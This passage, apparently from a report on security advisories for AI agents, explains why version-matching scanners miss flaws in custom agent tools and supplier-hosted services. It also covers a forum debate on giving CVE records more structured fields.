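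For that, the travel company has to compare the advisory with its own configuration. If several flaws match, it also has to work out whether an attacker could combine them. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, a company that sells scanners, argued at the July forum that CVE information should do more to show when flaws can be combined.

An agent can still have flaws after a clean scan by a tool that matches library versions. The travel company wrote the hotel assistant's `save_itinerary` for itself, so it has no CVE record and the scanner can't detect its missing path check. The scanner also can't check a service that runs only on a supplier's servers, because there is no installed version to compare.

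More structured fields would let scanners check whether an agent is set up in a vulnerable way, provided deployers also kept an inventory of their agents' tools and settings. Forum participants ranked the record format among the main areas for improvement, but several warned that it would be hard to change quickly.
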